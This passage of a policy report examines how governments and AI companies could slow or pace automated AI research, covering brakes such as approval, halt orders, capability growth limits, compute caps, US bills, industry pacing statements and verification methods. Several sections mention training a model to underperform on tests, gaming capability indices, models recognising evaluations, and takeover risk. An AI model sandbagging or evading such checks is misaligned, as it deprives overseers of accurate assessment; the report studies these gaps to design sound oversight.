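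Defining which research should count is harder. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that a poor definition could burden harmless experiments or create loopholes. They consider a test based on function, such as whether the company relies on the model's work or gives the model access to sensitive systems. This test targets the relevant uses but depends on what the company reports. They also consider a threshold for the total computing power a model uses while running. Regulators could verify that more easily, but it would cover some harmless uses and miss some dangerous ones.

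Charnock and colleagues define the relevant models by their tasks, including AI research, generating training data and evaluating models, whether or not the public can also use them. A narrower version would suit the development loop: a duty could begin when a model's output enters the training code, data or tests of a successor above the legal computing threshold. A researcher who tried an idea on a small model and discarded it would have no duty. In the example, the duty would begin in January, and the wider roles in February and April would each require an update. Companies would have to track where their models' output goes, as they already must to sort delegated tasks by risk.

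## Slowing or stopping development from outside the company

The rules in force mostly require a company to report on its internal research, and they give officials little power to stop it. An outside brake is a mechanism, controlled by neither the developer nor its models, for slowing or stopping development. Some of the demand for one comes from within AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides, a member of Congress who wants a federal body to track AI self-improvement.

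In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as speeding up or slowing down development depending on how well security and society's institutions are coping. This differs from a pause. He adds that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice, and that policymakers will turn to a flawed mechanism if no one has worked out a better one.

### Six kinds of brake

| Brake | Acts on | Trigger | Speed | Who uses it | Main cost | How development could continue |
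|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before training, internal use or release | One model at one step | The developer wants to take the step | Immediate once a licensing system exists | A licensing authority | Delays safe models too | Work before that step, and with models already approved |
| Order to halt an experiment | One project or model | Evidence of danger | Hours or days, if officials know of the project | An official with emergency powers | Idle chips and lost work | Similar work under another name or at another company |
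| Limit on capability growth | A company's pace | A measured or forecast rise above the limit | Months, because scores come after training | A regulator with its own testers | Useful abilities arrive later | Progress in skills that nobody measures |
| Cap on computing power | The size of a run, or the share of chips used for research | Planned use above the cap | Days, for a run that has not begun | A regulator with access to data-centre records | Stops harmless research too | Better algorithms, or more runs below the cap |
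| Required isolation | Links between research systems and the outside world | A set level of automation or capability | Probably a year or more to build | A regulator and its inspectors | Expensive facilities and slower work | At full speed inside the isolated network |
| Liability or compulsory insurance | The company's expected costs | Harm, or an insurer's opinion of the risk | Years through courts, sooner through premiums | Injured people, courts and insurers | Legal costs, and caution about useful products | The company accepts the risk |

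When officials require approval matters a great deal. Before training, they can prevent a dangerous model from existing, but they have to rely on forecasts of its abilities. Before release, they have the most evidence, but staff may already have spent months using the model to build its successor. Approval before internal use suits the development loop best, because officials can test the model before it shapes the next one. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in urging the Senate to require independent evaluation. Their letter called for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

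An order to halt is the most precise way to stop development, but it works only if the company can obey it. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Throttling is useful because officials who are unsure could slow a project while they examine the evidence. But if only the developer can operate the switch, the state still depends on the developer's cooperation. The plan from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience reduces this dependence because its monitors can freeze a run automatically. Ginns and colleagues would also have the outside panel report to a government body, bypassing the company's board if necessary.

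A strong government power to block AI models can be nearly useless if the legal threshold for using it is too high. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures, and both miss the same faults in the development loop. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

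Running AI research on an isolated network would hardly slow it, except by making the work less convenient. Isolation would help prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but it wouldn't reduce the damage from a biased data filter. Anthropic's doubts about isolated networks suggest that one would also take time to build.

Liability works even if no official understands the research, which is an advantage when the technology changes monthly. But a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the company could pay at most $50 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected bill is only $500 million. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap if insurers were willing to cover such losses, and an insurer that refused cover would in effect stop the project. Neither liability nor insurance works well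 for faults that stay inside the company, because nobody outside has grounds to sue.

### Two plans for preparing the brakes

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, argues that several ways of slowing or stopping AI development should be prepared together. Its many co-authors include Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They argue that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, while AI systems that a company can copy and run in parallel could add the equivalent of millions more. They read preliminary evidence as suggesting that this could compress years of progress into months, despite diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

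Chan and his co-authors want governments to gain visibility through embedded auditors and compulsory reporting, including on how far AI influences high-stakes research decisions. To constrain an acceleration, they propose:

- concrete safety requirements for continuing to develop or deploy models;
- a speed limit on the growth of capabilities;
- monitoring of high-stakes experiments, with the option of shutting them down;
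- secure, isolated environments for AI research, such as networks with no outside connection;
- international sharing of incidents, agreements to pace progress if necessary, and tools to verify those agreements;
- clearer rules on how deterrence between states would apply, to avoid unexpected escalation.

They would also prepare society for the effects, with emergency plans for a major cyberattack, a biological incident or a loss of control over AI. These proposals depend on one another. The power to shut down experiments is of little use if nobody monitors them, and a speed limit requires reports on the pace of research, which auditors would check.

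The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, is more cautious about slowing development. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning behind the July statement. They found some empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but thought the risks were hard to evaluate. In August, Epoch AI's benchmarking still showed no recent speedup across the field, although Anthropic's own figures did show one. METR later found a similar difference between Anthropic and the field.

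Fist and colleagues therefore propose conditional pacing. The government would decide in advance which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that activity to other work, such as serving existing models, building applications, making AI safer or making society more resilient. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate can accept such a rule because they expect it never to take effect.

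The 23 recommendations mostly prepare for that decision. Fist and colleagues chose measures that target serious and irreversible harm, do little to slow the spread of existing AI, and are useful even if the risks prove small. The measures also had to avoid penalising cautious companies and countries or creating a regulator that could easily be misused. The most important recommendation for slowing or stopping development from outside a company would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal centre that evaluates AI, at least $84 million a year and the power to place staff inside companies. The Institute had earlier suggested 184 staff for CAISI, enough to put a team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, in each of a dozen companies and have 112 left.

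Two parts of the plan look weak. It relies on incentives, and a company that expects to win the market through automated research may turn down any payment the government could plausibly offer. Fist and colleagues also oppose legally requiring companies to disclose figures on automation and pace, and prefer that companies publish them voluntarily. Officials could then struggle to tell when a company had crossed a threshold, unless CAISI's own staff had seen the figures.

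### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious frontier AI bills that were before Congress by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
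|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Status | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft, after an outline on 19 November |
| Main brake | Power to block dangerous models | Approval before release | Power to block models, and to limit growth or inputs |
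| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |

The FRONTIER Act has changed most. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increased with the developer's size, including independent audits and risk-management frameworks. A forum post from that month, *Congress moves at tech pace*, called it mainly a visibility bill, with an emergency power attached. The original would also have overridden some state laws, but the revised version would not. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. It would let a regulator block a dangerous model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards that a company would have to meet beforehand.

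The July version relied on disclosure to address internal use. Its duties, as Fist and colleagues describe them, closely resembled those in New York's law, with the Commerce Department receiving the confidential summaries.

The MONITOR Act would license advanced models, which Hashim and colleagues see as putting the Trump administration's current approach into law. Requiring approval before release strongly restricts products, but does much less to slow a company's use of its own models to develop new ones. The model in the earlier eight-month example would never need a licence because it is unreleased.

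Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test that model before the company starts using it internally. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models, and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft adds liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

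The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the emergency halts would be available almost immediately. If progress runs at twice its old pace, those 18 months would bring three years of ordinary progress. METR's time horizon would grow about 23-fold in that time if it doubled every four months. The growth limit would probably be the hardest part to prepare, so CAISI would need to begin designing it well before the law required it.

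Like any bill, all three will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

### Defining and measuring a growth limit

A limit on capability growth needs an index, a list of the models it covers, a period and a maximum. In its simplest form, the rule would require that

score of the best internal model today − score of the best internal model a year ago ≤ maximum yearly gain

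The index could resemble Epoch AI's. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, suggests adding private benchmarks to make the index harder to manipulate, and perhaps giving more weight to risky abilities such as automating AI research. The comparison has to cover internal models, because limiting only public ones would encourage companies not to release their best models.

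Suppose the maximum increase is 15 points a year, and a company's best model scored 150 last January. The rule lets the company reach 165 by this January, but it could stay at 150 for eleven months and then train a model that scores 165, giving outsiders no time to adapt to the intermediate steps. A second limit would prevent this, for instance by allowing each new model to score at most 4 points more than the one before and requiring at least three months between models.

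Nobody knows a model's score until the model exists, so the rule also has to cover training runs that unexpectedly produce a model above the limit. Deleting the model would be wasteful, and its developers would still know how they had made it. A company could instead lock the model away until the limit had risen far enough, and let outside evaluators confirm that nobody was using it. Testing early checkpoints would make such surprises less common.

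A developer could keep to this rule and still defeat its purpose, which is to leave enough time for testing and safeguards:

- It could train a model to do badly on the tests. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could usually detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks and checking whether hidden ability appears.
- It could concentrate on skills the index omits. If the benchmarks cover coding but not the choice of experiments, research judgment could double without moving the score.
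- It could run ten times as many copies of a model, or let each copy work for longer. The model's score under fixed test conditions would stay the same while the company's research sped up.
- It could divide abilities among several specialised models, each below the limit, and have them work together.
- It could rescore last year's model with better tools. If that raised the old score from 150 to 155, a new model at 170 would appear to have gained 15 points instead of 20.

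Testing the whole research system, with the tools and number of agents that staff really use, would close some of these gaps but make the test much more expensive and harder to repeat. Vague definitions are another difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, points out that there is no agreed method for evaluating recursive self-improvement. The framework would leave CAISI to develop one later with the companies it would evaluate. The commentary also notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

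Lifland and colleagues propose a simpler rule that would slow the loop without an index. Companies could use a model for AI research only at least nine months after it finished training. With time horizons doubling every four months, researchers would be using models with about a fifth of the newest models' time horizon. The more AI was speeding up research, the more the rule would slow progress. The public would also usually get a model before the company's own researchers could use it, whereas now the researchers get it first.

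Auditors would have to decide what counts as helping with AI research. A company could also improve the tools around an old model without retraining it, so its training date alone would not determine how useful the model was.

Lifland and colleagues consider a limit on risk better still, at least in theory. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below a maximum. In their example, three companies are each allowed a risk of about 1% per month of an irreversible AI takeover. If the risks are independent, the combined risk reaches about 40% after 17 months. They call this limit enormously high, and mention it alongside a 75% risk if development continues at full speed. The percentages are examples, and no existing method could tell a 1% monthly risk from a 3% one. An index of capabilities is a cruder measure, but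 two testers could at least compare their results.

### Why a fixed compute cap weakens

Computing power is easier to measure than capability, since chips are physical objects in large buildings. A cap on it also stops one of the main sources of growth. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, reported that the computing power used to train the largest models was doubling about every seven months, or growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. But a cap on the number of operations does not limit what a company can achieve with them. Effective compute shows why:

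E = C × A

Here C is the number of operations and A is the algorithms' efficiency relative to today's. If efficiency triples each year, then a year from now a cap of 10^27 operations will allow what 3 × 10^27 operations would achieve today. If research on algorithms runs twice as fast, efficiency triples twice in that year, and the same cap will allow what 9 × 10^27 operations would achieve today.

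Estimates of efficiency gains vary widely. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI found that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is nearly a threefold gain each year, with a plausible range from just under twofold to just over fivefold. The estimate covers a period before coding agents, so efficiency may now be growing faster.

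| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^27 cap allows after one year | After two years | Cap that would hold effective compute steady after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| 3x | 3 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| 5x | 5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 9x (3x at double speed) | 9 × 10^27 | 8.1 × 10^28 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

A regulator could lower the cap as efficiency improves, but it would need frequent measurements. If efficiency improves ninefold a year, effective compute can rise ninefold between yearly resets of the cap, or about 1.7-fold between quarterly resets. The company knows the most about its own algorithms and has a strong incentive to understate their efficiency.

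A cap on the size of single training runs can speed up the search for better algorithms, because a company that can't use its chips for one enormous run may use them for experiments instead. Under Redwood Research's formula, doubling the chips used for experiments raises the pace of algorithmic progress by about 37%.

Companies can also spend more computing power on running a model, which a cap on training may not count. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* says the effects depend on whether the extra power serves outside users or forms part of a more complex training programme inside the company. In the second case, a model might work for a long time on difficult problems and a successor might learn from its answers, so a cap would also have to count the power used to produce those answers. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026)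 examines the same problem for a proposed international halt that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. That limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model to be among the most advanced, but if efficiency tripled each year, a run at the limit would match a 10^25 run of today in just over two years.

Capping the share of chips that a company uses for research avoids the problem of counting runs. Lifland and colleagues suggest that at least 70% of a company's computing power should serve outside customers and 25% should go to safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. The company would also have to publish nearly all the code and results of its safety research, to stop it from relabelling capabilities work as safety. If it used the safety share to improve capabilities, it would be paying for work that its competitors could also use.

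The effect of such a cap would also fade, though more slowly. Suppose a company now uses half its chips for research, so that a 5% cap would cut its research chips to a tenth of the present number. Under Redwood Research's formula, algorithms would improve at about 35% of the old pace if AI gave researchers no help. They would improve at 76% of that pace if AI multiplied researchers' labour by 4, and at 139% if it multiplied it by 12. The real figures would probably be lower, because AI agents would also have to run on the 5%. But a fixed share slows research least when AI is most capable, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that this is the opposite of what a cap should do.

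California senators introduced a package of AI bills on 7 December that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and plans for emergency shutdowns, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the bills, which would take effect in April 2027. It would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers use for frontier AI research, and make them wait a set period after a model's last training before using it to automate such research. The bill covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill, and they advised one of its co-sponsoring organisations.

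### Objections and replies

The most obvious drawback of slowing AI is losing benefits that faster progress would have brought, including new medicines. Fist and colleagues take this seriously but reply that pacing could still allow much faster progress than today's. If companies moved chips from internal research to customers, people would also get more use out of existing models. This reply is convincing for limits on automated research, but not for a general ban on new data centres, which some members of Congress have proposed. Even with limits only on automated research, a drug that only a better model could discover would arrive later.

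Most of the halts officials order could be unnecessary, even if their tests are good. Suppose 4 of 100 experiments are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. It flags about 13 experiments, of which nearly 10 are safe. An emergency order should therefore expire after a few days unless officials produce stronger evidence, and the company should have a quick way to appeal. Some false alarms are justified, provided each is short, because missing a dangerous experiment may cause permanent harm, while a wrongly stopped one can usually start again.

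A government with the power to slow or stop AI development could abuse it, using vague safety standards to punish a company it disliked or protect one it favoured. Lifland and colleagues consider this a serious weakness of their own preferred limit on risk, because bias in an assessor's judgment is hard to prove. A compute cap is harder to abuse because it applies the same number to every large company and makes exceptions easier to spot. Fist and colleagues warn that without any limit, one company could gain a great deal of power from internal models far better than anything the public has. Fixed rules, published orders and court review would help guard against government abuse while still allowing limits that keep one company from gaining that much power.

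The hardest objection to any country slowing or stopping development alone is that foreign rivals could catch up. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the United States led China by four to eight months in capabilities. They thought China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and algorithms. The United States could therefore slow down for a while and speed up again if its lead became too small. Better security could even lengthen the lead by making it harder for foreign agents to steal newly trained models.

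These estimates are uncertain and come from people who favour slowing down. They also assume that officials would notice a shrinking lead in time and that companies could return to full speed quickly. Leicht calls it a blunder to halt development and later resume from a worse position. Export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, which Fist and colleagues want to strengthen, could allow more time. But even on the favourable estimate, one country acting alone could slow down for about a year, so a longer slowdown would need agreement among rivals.

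## Agreeing a slowdown between companies and countries

The problem that limits one country acting alone also limits one company, only sooner, because the leading companies are closer together. If a company stops while its rivals carry on, the frontier moves again as soon as the nearest rival catches up:

delay at the frontier = the pause or the company's lead, whichever is shorter

If its rivals keep their pace, a company that is three months ahead and pauses for six months delays the frontier by three months and restarts three months behind. The delay could be longer if rivals slow down without a leader to learn from, or if the company's willingness to give up its lead persuades some of them to pause too. In its June essay, Anthropic wrote that a pause by one company could begin immediately but "would change who the front-runner is" without starting any wider deliberation.

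Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company may prefer that everyone slows down rather than races, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. A promise to slow down is therefore worth little unless the other companies can see whether it is kept.

### The statements of 2026

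Anthropic's June essay contains the clearest conditional promise. The company expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if systems existed to verify a slowdown and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country to take part. The promise is worth having, but "expect" is weaker than "commit", and nobody can hold Anthropic to it until the verification systems exist.

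The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, requests tools for pacing but does not ask anyone to slow down now, so people who disagree about whether a slowdown is necessary could all sign it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the text. By one first-day count based on LinkedIn headcounts, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. In the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous.

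OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" AI might speed up development so much that the world would need to pace it. Signatories at Google DeepMind included Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment. Neel Nanda, a researcher there, wrote that a change of pace "may be needed, but will be hard and needs prep". Mowshowitz lists no endorsement from Google DeepMind itself.

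Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that companies must slow the growth of capabilities without halting training. His reasons are AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposes placing evaluators inside each company, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI business supported the idea within hours. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, and Washington then called it a hoax.

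In the November sequel, Amodei calls for a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

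A waiting period delays research by less than its length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make them 20% faster. In 14 days with the old model, they do what would take 11.7 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait sets the company back 2.3 days per model generation. A 90-day wait would set it back 15 days. If the new model would double their speed, the delays rise to 7 and 45 days, so the rule has more effect when AI matters more to research. The main benefit of the wait may be time to test a model before researchers use it to develop the next one, since Anthropic's safety and security staff can use the new model during the wait.

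OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that the company's September pause in both training and evaluation came "at a real competitive cost". In *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Kanchwala reports that Altman supports independent auditors and shared standards, and distinguishes pacing from stopping.

Chinese developers are largely missing from this exchange. Mowshowitz names no Chinese company among the July signatories' employers. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies that signed promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so the promise creates no common limit and does not require a company to stop when a rival does.

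### What an agreement has to settle

Anthropic notes that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It must also settle who joins, what they limit and how anyone checks compliance. The July statement leaves all six points to future work. The table compares the June promise and Amodei's essays with a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

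| | Anthropic's June promise | Amodei's two essays | Pachocki's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Developers at or near the frontier, in several countries | Companies in democracies first, then China if possible | Frontier developers |
| What they limit | Frontier development as a whole | Growth in capabilities, and use of new models in AI research | Training beyond an agreed score |
| What starts it | Others verifiably slowing down | A new, significantly more capable model, or gains in capability without matching gains in safety | Reaching the agreed score |
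| What ends it | Not specified | The end of the waiting period, or enough progress on safety | A concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI |
| Who judges | Not specified | A government agency and licensed testers | Not specified |
| How anyone checks | Systems that do not exist yet | Evaluators inside companies | Scores that companies publish |

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that if a model failed tests for dangerous abilities, its developer would pause, and then the other developers would too. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that a company should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A failed test is easier to justify to the public as a trigger than a date or a score, but models may recognise that they are being tested or become too capable for the tests to measure.

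Ending a slowdown may be harder than starting one. A 2025 open letter, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, called for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". Both conditions are sensible, but people could reasonably disagree for years about whether the world had met them, and a company has good reason not to join a pause that it thinks may never end.

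Competition law also makes it harder for companies to agree a slowdown among themselves, because an agreement between rivals to hold back products can look like a cartel. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* says that any industry-wide agreement could face antitrust challenges, and Amodei expects some kinds of coordination to need government support. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid this problem.

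### Perplexity as a common measure

Pachocki wants to base the limit on how well a model predicts text after its main training run. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gives each correct next token. OpenAI measures this on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a typical probability of 37% for the correct token), and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76 (47%). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 (about 50%).

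Such a limit is easier to enforce because it applies to the finished product of research, so nobody has to decide which of a company's thousands of experiments count. But the experiments would continue below the limit, and their results could accumulate and cause a sudden jump when the limit rose.

Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one divides the file into 1,000 tokens, its average loss per token is 0.80. If the other divides it into 1,250, its average is 0.64, which would put it beyond Pachocki's window even though its predictions are no better. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens would solve this, but each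 company also tests on its own private code, so they would still need a shared text that none of them had trained on.

The larger gap is that a cap on the main training run does not cover later training. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to Pachocki on 4 December that capping only the main run would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". He gave the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Their loss is nearly the same, about 0.904, so a limit on perplexity alone would have treated them equally, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

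Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and proposes using other measurements too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would be good but worse than other ways of pacing. They also think companies could game it, since a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, however well it did research.

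### Checking a large training run

Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding a large secret training run, because it needs so much equipment. Suppose an Nvidia H100, an older AI chip, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. It would then take 30,000 of these chips a little over three months to complete a run of 10^26 operations. With cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Newer chips would need less power, but the site would still show up in purchase records, electricity supply and satellite images.

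Counting chips works best at the factories, since very few can make the most advanced ones. But the count has to be very accurate. If a country has 5 million AI chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them, the missing 50,000 could complete the same run in two months.

Inspectors visiting a data centre can confirm how many chips it holds and how they are connected, but not what the chips compute. Some of that can be inferred from outside the machines, because chips that train one model together exchange updates constantly, while chips that answer customers' questions exchange less data. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart because the model spends much of its training attempting tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

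Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* sets out a more precise check. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights held in their memory, and the developer would keep records of how it trained each model. Inspectors would take fingerprints from a random sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the records were true. This could expose an undeclared training run on monitored chips, but not on chips the inspectors don't know about. The recording would also have to be hard to tamper with.

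In their 2025 report *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues review the wider set of options and describe six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale development, but many of the devices have yet to be built or stress-tested. The report covers work that uses thousands of high-end chips, which leaves out much of the research that AI is now automating.

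### Checking automated research

Automated research consists of many small experiments and a great deal of ordinary model use. An experiment of 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of the run above, takes 100 of the same chips about three days. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, inspectors who examined 10 at random would have a 97% chance of finding a run on 30,000 of them:

1 − 0.7^10 = 97%

Inspectors would have a 1% chance of finding a 100-chip experiment, and raising that to 95% would take a sample of about 3,000 chips. They would then have to show that the experiment broke the rules. A test of a new training method might be for safety, a customer or the next frontier model, and the chips would do similar work in all three cases.

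Agents are even harder to check. An agent that writes training code uses a finished model in the same way as a customer's agent that writes accounting software. The model's weights don't change, so fingerprinting them doesn't help, and the traffic between chips looks normal. An inspector would have to read the work itself to tell the two apart, and a company would be reluctant to let a rival or a foreign government do that.

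A waiting period is easier to verify than a general limit on automated research, because inspectors could use access records to confirm that no capabilities team used the new model for 14 or 90 days, without judging what the work is for. Anthropic's exemption for safety and security work weakens this check, since someone would have to confirm that those teams weren't also improving the next model. A stricter rule could keep the exempt teams' code and results out of the successor until the wait ended, though that would delay some useful safeguards.

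Staff can reveal violations that checks on machines miss. If 500 people work on a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If AI agents do most of the work and only 20 people know about the project, the chance falls to 18%. Automation therefore makes staff less likely to expose a violation, and also makes the research harder to observe. Interviews are also less reliable in countries where employees could go to prison for speaking to foreign inspectors.

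An agreement among American companies looks much easier to check than one that includes China. Outside evaluators already work at Anthropic, and similar teams could compare access records across several companies. Anthropic says training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build the infrastructure and trust they needed.

### What the United States and China have agreed

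The two governments agreed in 2026 to talk about AI, but no published text limits how either country develops it. Most claims about what they agreed come from officials' separate accounts.

After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay and linked to a White House fact sheet on the visit. The fact sheet gives one government's account, so it is weaker evidence than a text both sides have signed. The channel could still help, because officials who can quickly ask about a strange incident are less likely to mistake it for an attack.

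Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". These statements are compatible, but neither specifies what a company or laboratory would have to do differently.

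US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such commitment in any written statement released after the talks. Even if the leaders agreed to it, it would not slow automated research in either country, because it concerns the use of AI in war.

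### Arguments over a slowdown

The main case for a coordinated slowdown is that current models show many of the faults that safety researchers need to study. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, but he believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. The argument depends on companies using the time well. Anthropic has started to do so. Parekh reports that it has moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved.

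Opponents fear that careless developers would catch up while careful ones obeyed a slowdown. Anthropic acknowledges this risk, so its promise depends on verification. Amodei rejects a full stop because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America's advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead on frontier models would become military domination. If manufacturing, energy and alliances matter as much as he suggests, delaying AI by a few months would harm the United States less than Amodei fears.

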